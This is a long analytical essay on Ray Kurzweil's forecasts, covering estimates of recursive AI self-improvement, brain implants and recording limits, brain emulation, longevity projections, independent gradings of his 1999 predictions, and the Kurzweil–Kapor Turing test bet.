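In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They ask whether better AI would keep speeding up AI research if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee it, because the automated researchers might still run out of easy improvements.

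Their estimate multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per point} \times \text{points gained from efficiency} > 1$$

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less training compute to reach a given level. By their estimates, efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last number is about 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to Epoch's index.

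The middle number is unknown, but it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product to exceed 1. This means one extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

To see how close this is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 thought Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came from those 16 points, productivity would have risen by only about 9 percent per point, compounded.

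At that rate, one point of progress leads to about 0.56 of a further point, which leads to 0.56 of that, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. In the model, this feedback would therefore more than double the rate of progress that growing staff and computing power would produce alone, but progress would fade if those inputs stopped growing.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The next table shows the threshold for three of them, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

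| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per index point | Productivity gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 12 times |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 9 times |
| 10 times | 7% | 3 times |

Under the highest estimate, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. But the paper describes that figure as very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so doing their tasks faster doesn't speed up the whole project by the same factor. The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining seems reasonable, though it's uncertain how far short it falls.

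The feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI is probably getting stronger. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Both figures suggest that the companies find AI increasingly useful in their own work, though neither measures research progress, since more code isn't necessarily better.

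*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model and warns against judging the feedback by the speed of progress. Feedback can pass the critical strength before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while feedback is still below that strength. If companies share improvements, the industry can pass that point even if no single company has.

### Spurts, narrow skills and money

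Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee superintelligence, because the loop can weaken again. Suppose two parts of a system each use half of its computation, and AI learns to make one of them use almost none. The total falls by about half, and further progress on that part saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

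Acceleration could also remain narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, including much of programming and mathematics. Progress on these tasks may be enough to speed up AI research for a time without bringing similar gains in medicine, management or politics. Chalmers had noted that an ability that improves itself might not improve the other abilities people care about, nearly all of which superintelligence would require.

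The wider economy matters because AI companies have to pay for more chips. If AI raises their revenue, they can buy more computing power, which improves AI and raises revenue again. This adds a second feedback loop to the one in research, and it could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone couldn't. At present it depends heavily on investors, who are putting in money because they expect future demand. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

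If customers don't find enough valuable uses for AI, investment will slow, and the growth of computing power will slow with it. An intelligence explosion driven purely by software could in principle avoid this limit, but researchers currently use most of their computing power for experiments. Epoch estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for the final training of its models.

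### What forecasters expect

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put it at 8 percent.

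Forecasts of general AI are just as far apart. In July 2026, the community on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

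Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much harder test than building a better language model. A system could meet Clark's description years before it met the institute's. The institute also says recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Still, both of its medians fall after 2045, so by those estimates even human-level machines would arrive later than Kurzweil expects the singularity.

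## Merging human brains with machines

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with superintelligent machines by merging with them. This part of his forecast depends on medicine and brain science as well as computing, so predicting when computers will match the brain's processing power isn't enough to predict when the merger will happen.

### Robots in the capillaries

In 2001 Kurzweil proposed that people inject or swallow billions of nanobots, robots about as small as a blood cell. The nanobots would travel through the blood to the brain, spreading through the capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels. Each one would detect when nearby neurons fired and could also make them fire or stop them from firing.

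The robots would communicate wirelessly. If one detected a signal from a neuron and another then made a distant neuron fire, the two robots would act as a new connection in the brain. They could also exchange signals with artificial neurons running on computers elsewhere. Kurzweil wants to attach these to the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, and expects the first links in the 2030s. Publishers Weekly's review of his latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), quotes his forecast that interfaces will "vastly expand our neocortices with layers of virtual neurons" around 2045. He thinks the neocortex recognises patterns in layers, from simple shapes up to abstract ideas, so more layers would allow ideas nobody can have now.

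Kurzweil preferred robots to surgical implants because they could reach billions of places in the brain and leave on command. As evidence that they could communicate with neurons, he cited a "neuron transistor" from a Max Planck Institute, which could detect or trigger the firing of a nearby neuron. He thought the only remaining problems were size and cost.

A red blood cell is about 8 micrometres wide and has to bend to get through a capillary, so a rigid robot that size would block the vessel if it stayed in place. It would have to be much smaller, or leave the blood and enter the brain tissue. Radio is also difficult at this scale because an efficient antenna is about half a wavelength long. An 8-micrometre robot would therefore need a wavelength of about 16 micrometres, which is infrared light, and water absorbs that within about a hundredth of a millimetre. Ultrasound travels better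 through tissue, but the implants that engineers at Berkeley powered with it in 2016 were a few millimetres long.

Nobody has built a working prototype of these robots, the network that would link billions of them, or an artificial piece of cortex that a person can think with. In 2025 engineers at ETH Zurich used magnets to steer drug-carrying capsules through the blood vessels of pigs. The capsules were far wider than a capillary and didn't communicate with neurons.

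In The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, the science writer Sam Kean asks whether a brain could make sense of what it received from a machine. Kurzweil himself says that AI programs work very differently from human thought. When IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, its third guess for an elected body with 736 members was "universal suffrage". Artificial neurons that closely imitated real ones might avoid this mismatch, but designing them would require a detailed understanding of the brain, which has been slow to develop. Kurzweil nevertheless expects human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s.

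### How many neurons can scientists record?

The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) reports that this estimate was based on 56 studies, with a doubling time of 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. The 2011 paper also predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. This has largely come true, as researchers now routinely use thin silicon probes to record hundreds to thousands of neurons in animals.

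Going from 1,000 neurons to the whole human cortex takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{16 \times 10^9}{1{,}000}\right) \approx 24 \text{ doublings}$$

At 7.4 years each, this would take nearly 180 years.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Stevenson reduced his to six years. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on a neuroscience blog, fitted a double exponential to the electrode data and found that the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 years. Stevenson then reanalysed the data and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions. For optical imaging, which records neurons with a microscope, xcorr's estimate was a little under two years.

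| Estimate | Doubling time | Years from 1,000 neurons to 16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | 177 |
| Stevenson's first update | 6 years | 144 |
| Stevenson's 2021 reanalysis | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 108 to 134 |
| xcorr, electrodes | 3.6 years | 86 |
| xcorr, optical imaging | about 2 years | 48 |

The table assumes that each rate stays constant. But even xcorr's double exponential reaches only a million neurons by 2045, 14 doublings short of the whole cortex. To cover the whole cortex by the end of 2039, the number of neurons would have to double about every seven months from now on.

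Imaging looks more promising because it already records more neurons. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) reports a recording of one million neurons in a mouse, about a tenth of its cortex. If that number doubled every two years, it would reach 16 billion around 2049. But the method detects calcium that enters a neuron when it fires, and calcium levels change too slowly to show exactly when that happens. Tissue also scatters light, so deep neurons are hard to see. Urai and colleagues guess that recording every neuron in a mouse brain could be two decades away or more than a century.

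These extrapolations have the same weakness as Kurzweil's own, since a new method could change the rate. Nanobots would be such a method, so the trend can't rule them out. An interface may also not need every neuron, because many neurons fire in coordinated patterns. Musacchio describes a study of walking in which three such patterns accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in the activity of spinal neurons. This helps explain why implants with few electrodes can already decode movements. It is much harder to say whether a small sample would be enough to add new layers to someone's thinking.

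### Implants in 2026

Neuralink, a company Elon Musk co-founded, makes the best-known brain implants. Its trials had 21 participants at the end of January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's own publications. The trials are open in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and no health authority has approved the device for general use.

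Neuralink's surgical robot inserts threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. The participant tries to move a hand, and software translates the neurons' activity into cursor movements. Participants report that after a few minutes they no longer think about the hand. Some also control a robotic arm, and a newer trial aims to turn brain activity into speech. After the threads partly pulled out of the first participant's brain, Neuralink changed its procedure, and it says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 people.

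Neuralink reports that healthy people using a mouse transmit 8 to 10 bits per second on average, and that several participants have reached this range. One exceeded 10 bits per second in his first week. Participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers that stood for letters.

Synchron, another company, already reaches the brain through the blood vessels. Surgeons thread its implant from a vein in the neck to a large vein beside the part of the cortex that controls movement, without opening the skull. The implant has 16 electrodes and is far too big for a capillary.

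These results matter a great deal to people who can't move or speak, but they don't yet show that an implant can make a healthy person think or communicate faster. Neuralink's device has about one electrode for every 16 million neurons in the cortex, and its best users control a cursor about as well as other people do with a mouse.

### Ten bits per second

More electrodes may not raise that speed much. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. They count only differences that matter to the result. An expert typist writes two words a second, a word has about five characters, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

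$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason. In blindfold competitions, people study a Rubik's cube before they solve it without looking. A record-holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ possible arrangements, or about 65 bits, which is 12 bits per second with hardly any movement. (Zheng and Meister print the number of arrangements as $4.3 \times 10^{16}$, but their 65 bits match the larger, correct figure.)

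The next table compares this with other tasks. The rates for the Neuralink typing and the speech implant are calculated from their words per minute, using the same method as for the typist.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Handwriting through an implant, 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Typing through a Neuralink implant, 40 words a minute | 3 |
| Speaking through an implant, 62 words a minute | 5 |
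| Typing on a keyboard, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the exact limit is in dispute. The figures for speech and reading are several times higher than 10 bits per second, partly because researchers make different allowances for how predictable language is. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published on the website of the implant maker Paradromics, puts the ceiling at under 50. Even 50 is far below the roughly one billion bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate the senses take in.

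Musk has said that Neuralink exists to solve a "bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would send about 10 bits per second through an implant too, so a telephone would work just as well. Jiang (2026) argues more cautiously in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that measurements of people who act through their bodies can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain. But an implant might also pick up a word that the user considered and rejected, so the user would still have to spend time confirming what they meant.

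A better reply for a defender of Kurzweil is that he wants to enlarge the cortex, whose parts exchange information much faster than a person can speak or type. Zheng and Meister estimate that neurons carry about two bits each time they fire. If 16 billion neurons fire once a second, they transmit about 32 billion bits per second. A limit on the speed of behaviour therefore doesn't apply to a link between real and artificial neurons.

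But a lack of neurons doesn't seem to explain why the brain is slow. Zheng and Meister point out that the prefrontal cortex alone has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains, yet people still follow only one train of thought at a time. Nobody knows why, and until somebody does, there is little reason to expect more neurons to speed up thinking.

Kurzweil's 2001 prediction that nanobots would expand human memory a trillionfold is open to a similar doubt. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than four gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's connections could hold up to about 50 terabytes, over 10,000 times as much. Extra storage could still help because people forget things, but capacity doesn't appear to limit learning.

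Jiang also doubts that an interface could install a physical skill directly. A pianist's skill depends on the size and strength of the hands and on corrections learned through practice, so one pianist's brain activity wouldn't work in another person's body. Stimulating the brain might still make practice more effective.

### Copying a brain

Kurzweil treats copying a brain as separate from using robots to add to a living one, and as more controversial. Copying means recording all of one person's neurons and connections and running the result on a computer.

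It's unclear whether a copy of someone's brain would be the same person. Kurzweil imagines that someone copies him while he sleeps. The copy has his memories and insists that it is him, but he concludes that it can't be, because he is still there. He then imagines replacing his neurons with artificial ones a few at a time. Nobody notices a change at any step, yet the result is the same as making a copy and destroying the original. Both procedures preserve him if a person is a pattern, but not if a person is a particular brain. Others think he would survive gradual replacement but not copying, because only gradual replacement keeps consciousness continuous. No test could settle this, since the copy would give the same answers whether or not it was him.

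Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which reproduces only a brain's behavior, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make something up.

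An emulation needs a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. Researchers make one by cutting a dead brain into very thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. AI now does much of the tracing. Researchers have completed several connectomes of adult fruit flies. They have also imaged whole brains of young zebrafish, but are still correcting the maps. The cost per neuron has fallen from about 16,500 dollars for the first worm connectome to about 100 dollars for recent zebrafish work. At that price, mapping the 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about 10 trillion dollars, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

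A connectome can already predict some behaviour. Philip Shiu and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), built a model of the fly brain from its wiring and from predictions of which neurons excite or inhibit others. Each model neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they switched on the model's sugar-detecting neurons, the model correctly predicted neurons that make the fly start to feed.

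A connectome, or map of a brain's wiring, doesn't by itself show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Scientists have to get that from molecular measurements or from recordings of the living brain, and they rarely have recordings and a connectome from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has recorded every firing of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They recommend starting with worms, flies and young zebrafish, where researchers can check a model against the animal, because nobody knows which biological details an emulation can leave out. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

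### Living long enough

Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. He thinks medicine will keep people alive until then by reaching "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy each year. He expects this around 2030 for people who take good care of their health. According to The American Scholar, he thinks medicine will largely overcome ageing by the end of the 2030s. His forecast relies partly on nanobots that would repair organs and adjust the contents of the blood.

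A short calculation shows how fast medicine would have to improve. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles with about every eight years of age. If $r$ is the fraction by which medicine cuts the death rate at every age each year, the risk for someone aged $x$ after $t$ years is approximately

$$a \cdot 2^{x/8}(1-r)^t$$

where $a$ sets the overall level. A person's own risk stays constant as they age only if $2^{1/8}(1-r) = 1$, which makes $r$ about 8.3 percent. In rich countries, death rates have usually fallen by 1 to 2 percent a year. A steady fall of 2 percent adds about 2.3 years of life per decade, well short of the ten that escape velocity requires. Escape velocity also wouldn't make anyone immortal. Someone whose risk stayed at 1 percent a year would live another 100 years on average.

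Recent data go against Kurzweil's forecast. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied death records from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall during that period. They define radical life extension as a gain of three years per decade, less than a third of escape velocity, and consider even that implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself. They estimate that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100.

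Forecasts of a ceiling on life expectancy have a poor record, though. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about two and a half years per decade for 160 years, repeatedly passing limits that experts had proposed. The biologist Steven Austad accepts that treating one disease at a time brings smaller and smaller gains, but he expects drugs to slow ageing itself. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that someone then alive would live to 150, a bet their heirs will settle in 2150.

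Olshansky's exception for slower ageing leaves room for both Austad's view and Kurzweil's. Past death rates can't show what a treatment that doesn't yet exist would do. But no treatment has been shown to slow ageing in people enough to approach escape velocity, and testing one takes time even if AI finds it quickly. Kean makes this point about drugs in general, which still need trials in living people. Researchers testing a drug against ageing would have to wait years to see whether the people taking it lived longer.

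## How the dated predictions have turned out

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, so those predictions can already be checked, unlike his forecasts for 2029 and 2045. Kurzweil has graded his predictions for 2009, and volunteers have graded both sets. He scored the 2009 predictions at least twice as high as the volunteers did.

### Kurzweil's own score

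People often say that 86 percent of Kurzweil's predictions come true. The figure comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), in which he graded 147 of his own predictions about 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The 86 percent is the 127 predictions he rated entirely or essentially correct.

He calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within the next year or two. He argues that his predictions in the book were made by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

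Kurzweil also predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009. He described this prediction as off by a few years, because IBM was building a computer that fast which would start work in 2012. As with price-performance, the error looks smaller when measured in years. The fastest supercomputer in late 2009 performed fewer than two quadrillion calculations per second, less than a tenth of the predicted speed.

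The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and graded 102 of them, or 94 percent, as correct or essentially correct. His score fell by eight percentage points in the recount, mainly because the number of partially correct predictions rose from three to 17.

### The volunteers' scores

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent grading of 172 statements about 2009 and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He recruited volunteers from Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and from a futurology forum on Reddit. Nine of them made 531 assessments, choosing from true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Each worked through the statements in a random order, so those who stopped early didn't choose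 which ones they graded.

Armstrong told assessors to allow each prediction two extra years, until 2011, and not to mark it down for being obvious. He also told them not to give an ambiguous prediction the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

A separate group of volunteers graded the same predictions on the website Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 assessors grading 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results: 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

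The table combines the "weakly" grades with the clear ones. For Kurzweil's own gradings, the middle column contains the predictions he called partially correct.

| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Partial or undecided | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
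| Armstrong's nine assessors | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Volunteers make mistakes too, and some may not have known which products were already on sale. Still, every independent group in the table gave Kurzweil a score below 50 percent.

It is harder to say whether 42 percent is a bad score. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also found his predictions surprisingly good. But there is no comparable score for other well-informed people in 1999, and some of the predictions were much easier than others. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads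 would still be mostly conventional. Only the second prediction was true, and a reader in 1999 would have learned very little from it, but the pair still scores 50 percent.

### How wording changes the grade

In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, examined Kurzweil's defences of his predictions. Rennie thought Kurzweil got a lot right but often joined a safe prediction to a doubtful one, then defended both by stretching the meanings of ordinary words.

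Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes and that people would commonly wear them in clothing and jewellery. He graded this as correct, citing evidence that included music players clipped to sleeves, computers in hearing aids, and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. A reader in 1999 would probably have expected computers to be built into the jacket rather than carried in its pockets.

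Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He graded this as essentially correct, though he got close to a dozen only by including the printer and other devices on a person's desk. He expected the number to pass a dozen soon because he counted each core in the new multicore processors as a computer. Rennie asked how many of these devices were actually networked, apart from a phone and its wireless earpiece.

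The third example is a prediction that three-dimensional chips, with circuits stacked in layers, would be in common use. Kurzweil pointed out that manufacturers already used stacking for most image sensors. Rennie replied that such chips were still a niche product, and Kurzweil's essay cites analysts who expected one type to reach only 6 percent of the chip market by 2015. But Rennie agreed that they would soon spread, and they did. Samsung began mass production of flash memory with stacked cells in 2013.

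A forecaster's score also depends on whether the grader marks whole sentences or each claim within them. If a sentence makes four independent claims, each 80 percent likely to be right, the whole sentence has only a 41 percent chance of being right. Grading the claims separately would therefore give the forecaster about twice the score.

Rennie was also unimpressed by one of Kurzweil's most famous successes, his 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to worldwide networks of information. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on Minitel, a national network where they could look up telephone numbers and send messages. So the idea wasn't original, but Kurzweil still deserves credit for correctly expecting it to succeed in the United States. The New York Times had reported in 1987 that the vision of an electronic society had "proved illusory"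 there.

Rennie's best objection is about timing, which was Kurzweil's reason for making forecasts. A prediction that comes true only a few years late can still fail to serve that purpose, because a company that relied on his dates for self-driving cars or telephone translation would have launched its products years too early.

### Which predictions failed

The graded lists only partly support the expectation that Kurzweil would do well on hardware, where he has data, and badly on medicine, society and what people choose to buy.

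Some of Kurzweil's hardware predictions were wrong. He expected computers in 2019 to use carbon nanotube circuits, but chips are still made of silicon. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps all arrived, though several became good only shortly before 2019.

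Some of his social predictions were right. The assessors gave their highest grade for 2019 to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, and their next highest to the prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. The first was a prediction that a problem would persist, which is often easier to get right than a prediction of change.

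The clearest group of failures concerns virtual reality. All the assessors agreed on only five of the 105 statements, which they marked false, and all five were about simulated sights or touch. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so realistic that people couldn't tell whether someone was physically present. He also expected virtual touch to be so good that people would often prefer it even when their partner was nearby. These statements depend on one another, so a single wrong assumption about the technology made all of them fail.

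In other cases the technology worked, but people didn't want to use it as much as Kurzweil expected. He predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote by 2019. Video calls could have allowed this years earlier, but it happened only in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools.

Kurzweil's record in medicine looks poor, although there are few examples. In his 2001 essay he expected medicine to reach longevity escape velocity within ten years, but American life expectancy rose by only about two years over the decade. He also hoped drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply would greatly reduce cancer deaths. Rennie found a passage in which a fictional interviewer from the future tells Kurzweil that, because of these drugs, most forms of cancer are no longer major killers, and Kurzweil answers that he wasn't willing to predict that.

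He predicted that in 2009 the economy would still be growing and prices would be falling, both within the computer industry and outside it. The New Atlantis singles out this forecast from a Forbes review by Alex Knapp, who found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. The American economy was in a deep recession that year. Consumer prices fell slightly, so a generous grader could count part of the forecast as correct, but they fell because of the recession and cheaper oil, not because computers had improved.

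Some of the predictions he missed may still come true, only later. If everything happens about ten years after he predicts, most of his picture of 2019 should be accurate by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, it won't be accurate until 2039. Grading the 2019 list again in 2029 would help tell these explanations apart.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake, with interest, will go to a charity the winner chooses.

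*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges exchange text messages with one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The judges then do two things:

1. They say whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. They rank the candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

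The ranking test is harder than it looks, because a computer that the judges could not tell from a person would pass only about 56 percent of the time. The judges would be ranking the candidates at random, so half the time the computer's median rank would be 3 or 4, which is always enough. It would also pass with a median of 2 in another 1 of 16 trials, for a total chance of 9/16.

A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must win. With three trials, the perfect imitator would pass the ranking test in all of them 18 percent of the time and in at least two 59 percent of the time. A committee will have to settle such details. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or appoint someone, and those two members choose a third.

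Programs have already passed easier versions of the test. In 2014 the organisers of a contest said that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reports a much better experiment. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person, and 36 percent of the time when it wasn't. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

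GPT-4.5 did better than the real people in short conversations. The result doesn't settle the bet, because Jones and Bergen's judges were students and online volunteers with five minutes to divide between two conversations. The judges in the bet will have two hours for each candidate, much more time to notice contradictions or test whether a candidate can learn something new. They will also compare the computer with three people instead of one.

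Forecasters on Metaculus think Kurzweil will probably win. Barnett (2020) asked users there *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 of them together gave a computer an 85 percent chance of passing.

In a film Kurzweil made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win their bet, but argues that his own view of the future would still be "essentially correct". That seems fair if the question is whether machines can pass at all, but it is a less convincing defence of a method that is supposed to predict dates.

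### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

Critics sometimes suspect that futurists predict what they hope to experience. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date still within their own lifetime.

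In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They compared 95 predictions with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no sign of this pattern. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. That suggests a different bias, because an event 20 years away is close enough to be exciting but too far away for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon.

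Kurzweil doesn't fit that pattern well either, since 2029 was 30 years away when he chose it. Henry Adams chose a date more than a century after his death. But the test covered human-level AI, and the suspicion is stronger for technologies that would keep the forecaster alive. Kurzweil's longevity forecast has moved from about 2011 to about 2030, when he will be 82. One man's dates can't establish a general bias, and a forecaster who hopes to live forever could still be right about the technology.

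### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have made dated predictions too, and some have failed badly. Modis, for example, expected the share of Americans using the internet to level off at about 72 percent, but it is now more than 90 percent. He was right that growth would slow, since the share can't exceed 100 percent, but he put the ceiling much too low. His criticism of Kurzweil also depends on estimating a ceiling before growth reaches it.

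Panels of forecasters have underestimated AI as well. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a test of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7 percent of them, and the forecasters expected the best model in June 2022 to solve about 13 percent. It solved 50 percent, a score they hadn't expected until 2025. A computer can check the answers to these problems, so the error doesn't show that forecasters also underestimate how quickly people will put AI to use, which Kurzweil has often overestimated.

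## Whether more capable technology brings a better world

A forecaster who got every date right would have shown what machines will be able to do. Whether people will be better off is a separate question, so Kurzweil's sixth claim, that the outcome will be good, needs its own argument. Optimists seldom write that argument out in steps, but most of them rely on these premises:

1. Technology will keep getting more capable.
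2. Past gains in capability made most people's lives better.
3. When technology does harm, better technology repairs it.
4. The intelligent machines that people build will share human values.

The measurements of computing and AI give the first premise some support, at least for the next few years. The other premises mix facts with value judgements. To say that lives improved, people have to decide what makes a life better and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The third premise assumes that a later repair makes up for an earlier harm, even if it benefits different people from those who were harmed. The fourth assumes that people agree on enough values for a machine to share them.

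### From Kurzweil to Amodei

Kurzweil defends all four premises. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he devotes a chapter to rising literacy, falling poverty and other improvements, and argues that people overlook them because slow progress rarely makes the news. In *The Singularity Is Near* he proposes countering the dangers of engineered viruses and nanobots by developing defences more quickly. He expects AI to share human values because people will have merged with it.

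In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. His examples include the Green Revolution, which he says solved starvation, and vaccines, which he says solved pandemics. He cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and wants people to deliberately speed up technology to make the law come true. He also argues that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and calls deaths that the unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He doesn't apply the same reasoning to deaths that AI built too quickly might cause.

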